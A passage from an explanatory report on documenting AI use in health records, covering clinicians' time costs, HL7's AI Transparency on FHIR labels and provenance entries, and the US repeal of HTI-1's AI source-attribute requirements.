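The most obvious drawback of recording AI use is the time it takes. At 40 words a minute, the longer entry's 30 words take 45 seconds to type. A doctor who wrote 20 such entries a day would spend 15 minutes on them, about as much as the average American clinician in the five-centre study saved on documentation with an AI scribe. In England, that time would come out of very short appointments. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 NHS clinicians, mostly family doctors, about software that would help them choose treatments for patients with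 several long-term conditions. Saving time was one of their main requirements for using it. One described trying to weigh depression against kidney failure in a ten-minute conversation.

The record system can save most of this time by filling in everything except the reason. The remaining 22 words take about 33 seconds, and a competent note would include the ulcer and the endoscopy anyway.

Boilerplate is harder to prevent. If a hospital demanded an entry for every recommendation, doctors would soon paste in a line such as "AI output reviewed, clinical judgement applied." That appears to meet NHS Resolution's advice, but it would fit any patient. A lawyer who found it in 400 charts could easily persuade a judge that it meant nothing, and a doctor who had thought carefully about the recommendation would lose the benefit of having recorded it. "Bleeding ulcer three weeks ago at another hospital"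 is different because it contains a fact about this man that someone else can check. Hospitals could search a sample of entries for repeated phrases, which would suggest that the rule covers too many decisions.

An AI scribe could also fill in the reason without the doctor having thought about it, so the reason should come from what she says in the consultation or types herself.

As with flags on scans, a hospital could limit the rule to high-stakes decisions, but for those it should also apply when the doctor agrees with the AI. The federation's guidance doesn't go that far. Suppose the man had not mentioned his ulcer and the doctor was about to accept the recommendation. To write "Apixaban started as recommended, no recent bleeding," she would have had to ask him whether he had bled.

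## Marking AI output in health data: the HL7 guide and US certification rules

A record system can fill in the AI tool, its version and the time for the doctor, but the next hospital's system can find those details only if both systems use a shared format. Health Level Seven International (HL7), a non-profit body that writes standards for exchanging health data, is drafting such a format for AI. In 2024 the US government instead required vendors of record systems to describe their predictive tools to users, but it repealed that requirement in October 2026.

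### HL7, FHIR and the state of the guide

HL7's main modern standard is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire"). It divides a patient's record into small units called resources, such as a blood pressure reading, a diagnosis or a prescription. Because each type of resource has fixed fields, software at one hospital can request a diagnosis from another hospital's system and file it correctly. An implementation guide adds rules to FHIR for a particular purpose.

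HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is one of these guides. HL7 put a draft to a ballot around January 2026, and developers planned to test it at an HL7 event that month, according to *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025). By late November the text had reached version 1.0.0, for trial use, but there was no official release. It was still a working copy that changes regularly, and HL7 marks it as "not an authorized publication".

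The guide takes no position on where AI belongs in medicine. It defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that acts on health data in a way that might affect confidence in the data. By that definition, the kidney alert's default prescriptions would arguably count as AI output, even though the alert followed fixed rules.

### The label and the provenance entry

The guide requires a label with the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", on every resource that AI has produced or altered, even in part. HL7 treats the trustworthiness of data as a security matter, so the label sits with the resource's other security labels, where software can always find it in the same place. The label shows that AI was involved, but not which system was used, how much of the content came from it, or whether a clinician checked the content.

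Those details go into a provenance entry, a separate resource that points to the one it describes. The entry can contain:

- the AI system, with its manufacturer and version
- the prompt and the patient data that the system received
- the time the AI ran
- the resources it created or changed
- the people involved, including anyone who verified the output

The entry can also link to a model card, a standard description of an AI system that includes details such as who produced it and what data they trained it on. The guide works with two formats, one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one from the Coalition for Health AI, without recommending one over the other.

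Provenance entries are optional. The label was also optional until this summer because the drafters thought it could have adverse effects in some uses. *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), an account of an online meeting in August by the FHIR software company Health Samurai, describes the debate. John Moehrke, who helped write the guide, argued that without a compulsory label, software would have to search for a provenance entry every time. Almost all the developers who responded online agreed, and HL7's list of changes now includes the mandatory label.

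Including the label was the right decision. A hospital that receives a diagnosis with no provenance entry can't tell whether AI played no part or nobody recorded it. The label removes that ambiguity, at least between systems that follow the guide.

### A diagnosis before and after the doctor confirms it

In an invented case, a 63-year-old woman has two low kidney function results four months apart. At 9:05 software in her family doctor's record system suggests a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, stage 3a. At 9:20 Dr Osei looks at the results and confirms it. The guide leaves some choices to the system's designers, but in simplified form the system could store this:

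| Item | At 9:05 | At 9:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Chronic kidney disease, stage 3a | The same |
| Status | Unconfirmed | Confirmed |
| Label | AIAST | AIAST |
| Provenance: author | Kidney software, version 3.1 | The same |
| Provenance: inputs | Two blood results and the prompt | The same |
| Provenance: verifier | Nobody | Dr Osei |
| Model card | Link to the card for version 3.1 | The same |

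The label stays after Dr Osei confirms the diagnosis, because software still suggested it. Only the status and the verifier's name show that a doctor has accepted it. (The status field belongs to FHIR's ordinary format for diagnoses and would exist without the guide.)

A year later the woman moves, and a hospital in her new town asks for her diagnoses. It may receive any of three versions:

- **Diagnosis only:** stage 3a kidney disease, confirmed, with the AIAST label.
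- **Diagnosis and provenance:** the same, plus the software's name and version, the inputs and Dr Osei's name as verifier.
- **A printout or an older electronic format:** probably just the diagnosis, because the guide covers only FHIR.

The hospital could easily get the diagnosis without its provenance, because the link between them is stored only in the provenance entry. In *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), Moehrke reports a complaint from an HL7 test event that provenance is hard to work with. He suggests searching for an entry whenever the label appears, requesting the diagnosis and the entry together, or storing the entry inside the resource it describes.

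The receiving system must be able to recognise the label, but the guide doesn't require it to show the label to a doctor or act on it. In the London case, the label on the false diabetes diagnosis didn't stop the invitation to eye screening. A screening service could hold back invitations when a diagnosis has the label and no human verifier, but somebody would have to write that rule. A reader who commented on Moehrke's article called this "so what?" question the harder issue.

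Provenance is most clearly useful when a tool turns out to be faulty. If the vendor discovers that version 3.1 misread some laboratory units, the clinic can search for every entry that lists version 3.1 and recheck those patients. With labels alone, it would have to recheck every entry that any AI had helped produce.

### Sentences, edits and copies

Under the guide, a system can label either a whole resource or a single field as coming from AI. In a radiology report, for example, it can label just the coded conclusion. But a clinic note is usually sent as one block of text, and the guide provides no way to label a single sentence within it.

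If an AI scribe added "Abdomen soft, no masses found" to a note that the doctor otherwise typed herself, the note would carry the same label as one the scribe had drafted entirely. If the system stored each section separately, the label could at least narrow the search for the AI's text to the examination section. Finer tracking seems feasible, since Health Samurai's group was told of one team that links data extracted by software to the exact passage they came from.

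The guide applies the AI label to anything AI has influenced "in any way" and doesn't set an amount of editing after which the label no longer applies. A draft that a doctor has mostly rewritten therefore carries the same label as one she signed unchanged. In September 2025 Moehrke described the project's aim as showing a range, from data that AI wrote, through AI suggestions that a person approved, to data that a person wrote with some help from AI. An earlier draft of the guide had extra codes for this kind of context, but HL7 has since removed its experimental codes.

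The provenance entry can list the doctor alongside the software, but the words that she changed survive only if the system keeps the earlier version. (The same problem arises with the scribe drafts that vendors hold.)

Copying text can lose the label, because the label is attached to the resource and not to the words. If another doctor pastes the sentence about the abdomen into a new note, that note gets a label only if the record system has tracked the copying. The guide doesn't cover how to detect AI involvement, so each label is a declaration by the system that produced or changed the data. A note without a label might be free of AI, or it might come from a system that couldn't tell or doesn't follow the guide.

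If a doctor rejects an AI suggestion, the record may contain nothing to label. If Dr Osei had dismissed the kidney diagnosis, her system could have kept it and marked it as refuted, but many systems would discard it. This is a serious gap for liability, because a doctor who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong is the doctor most likely to need proof of what it recommended.

### A decision in the doctor's own words

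The guide's labels can't show how much an AI suggestion influenced a doctor who then wrote her own entry. Suppose Dr Osei reads the suggestion, closes the window and types, "Kidney function falling, likely chronic disease, repeat in three months." No software produced or altered that sentence, so there is no basis for labeling it as AI output.

The phrase "influenced by AI in any way" could include her sentence. Applying it that broadly would require the record system either to detect what she was thinking or to label every note written after any software had displayed anything, which would mean every note on a hospital ward with a deterioration score.

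FHIR partly solves this problem, because a provenance entry can list the information that went into a resource. Dr Osei's system could record that the software's suggestion was on her screen when she wrote the sentence. An investigator would still not know whether she would have written the same thing without it.

### Two practices in Germany

At the August meeting, Malte Sussdorff, a German developer, reported that he was using the guide in a live product at two outpatient practices with about ten doctors. The software transcribes speech and disguises the patient's identity before sending the text to a language model. The model proposes structured data, the doctor approves them, and the system saves the result with a provenance entry. If that description is accurate, rejected proposals never enter the record.

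Sussdorff's product recorded provenance but not the label, so it would not have met the current text. He opened a ticket during the meeting to add the label. He is building a small "AI assisted" marker that will appear beside any field AI has contributed to, and doctors will be able to click it to see the provenance.

An AI agent needed about an hour to connect the guide to his product, and the implementation took a day. A large hospital with dozens of vendors would find the work much harder than a developer who controls the whole product. There is no evidence yet on whether doctors click on the marker or whether it changes what they do.

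His product also showed that the guide has no rules for AI systems that use other AI systems' output. Moehrke said he would add a note that such chains are outside this version. Gino Canessa of Microsoft pointed out that transcription and extraction would each need their own provenance entry. Sussdorff already saves the transcript as a separate resource with its own entry and a label for dictation. With separate entries, an investigator could tell which step had introduced a wrong drug name.

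### What the US rule of 2024 required

A model card describes a system in general, and US rules have required something similar for almost two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for record systems. Vendors join voluntarily, but hospitals and doctors need a certified system to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

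ONC's 2024 rule, known as HTI-1, has applied to predictive tools since January 2025. A vendor that supplies one in a certified product, such as a sepsis alert, has to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's commentary, lists what they cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
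- the data it learned from
- how its developers validated it and how well it performs
- how they will maintain and monitor it

The description must be in plain language, either on the screen or through a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. Vendors must also manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors, "show me the source attributes!"

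The duty covers only tools that a vendor supplies as part of its certified product, not a chatbot on a doctor's phone. For those tools, the line about funding could matter a great deal. A doctor who looked up one of Practice Fusion's pain prompts and found an opioid manufacturer named as the sponsor would have had good reason to distrust it. But HIMSS notes that the older certification rules already asked for the funding source, so such a requirement does little to stop a company that wants to hide its sponsor.

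### The repeal

On 29 December 2025 the department proposed to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and to delete the source attributes. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that the changes to the program would save vendors 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or about 4,000 hours per vendor. The agency received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate criteria but wanted to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged.

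ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. It removed only 14 criteria, but it removed the AI provisions as proposed. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that vendors will no longer have to supply the source attributes, let users view and change them, or meet the risk management requirements. HTI-1's requirements remain in force until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

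ONC justified the removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the descriptions mainly serve the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

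The critics are right that clinicians are unlikely to read the descriptions. The evidence for this came from vendors, who had an interest in the answer, but it is plausible. Nobody expects a nurse to study how a sepsis model was validated during a shift. But a hospital committee that reads the validation results once, before buying the model, can help protect every patient the model later scores.

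ONC's reliance on the FDA is harder to defend. The exemption from FDA review assumes that clinicians can check the basis for the software's advice, but ONC, which is in the same department as the FDA, is now dropping descriptions of that basis partly because clinicians don't read them. A vendor that wants the exemption still has a reason to describe its tool, but no agency checks the description before sale.

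Whether the rule saves money depends on whose costs are counted. Hospitals and clinicians objected that it moves the work of vetting AI onto them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). In its analysis, ONC assumes that vendors will spend their savings on new technology rather than directly on lower prices. A large hospital group can write the 31 attributes into its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and demand new ones with every update, but a small practice has less bargaining power.

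The rule doesn't require vendors to remove existing descriptions, but certification will no longer require them to update the text when the model changes. An out-of-date description could mislead a committee more than a missing one. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of the year.

HTI-5 may also help the HL7 guide indirectly. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it will build future certification around FHIR, the only format the guide supports. But many rural clinics still exchange records in an older document format, and ONC has extended some of the requirements for that format to 2030.

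### Describing a tool and recording its use

HTI-1 made vendors describe their tools but did not make anyone record what a tool did for a particular patient. The description of a deterioration score is the same for the woman on the surgical ward as for everyone else. It can't show that her score crossed the threshold at 2:10. A provenance entry can, if the hospital chooses to create one:

| Question | HTI-1 description | AIAST label | Provenance entry |
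|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool and version ran? | Describes the tool, but not whether it ran for this patient | No | Yes |
| What did it say? | No | Marks the data as they now stand | Points to the output, though the original may not survive editing |
| When did the clinician see it? | No | No | Gives the time the AI ran, but not when its output was on the screen |
| What did the clinician do, and why? | No | No | Can name the person who verified the output, but not their reasons |

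The guide's provenance entry has a field named "reason", but it holds the AIAST code, so the clinical reason still has to go into the note. The EU's logging duty also covers a system's use, not just its description, but it leaves out the doctor's reasons too.

WISeR, a Medicare pilot, uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and clinical review raised the share to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI had not (22 of every 38). No model card would have contained that figure, because it depended on how the AI and the reviewers handled real requests.

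A record that AI was used is hard to interpret without a description of the tool. A radiologist sued for rejecting a correct AI flag would need the provenance entry to prove which version marked the scan, and the description to show how often that version was wrong. After 28 December, her hospital may not have the description unless it asked for it in the contract.
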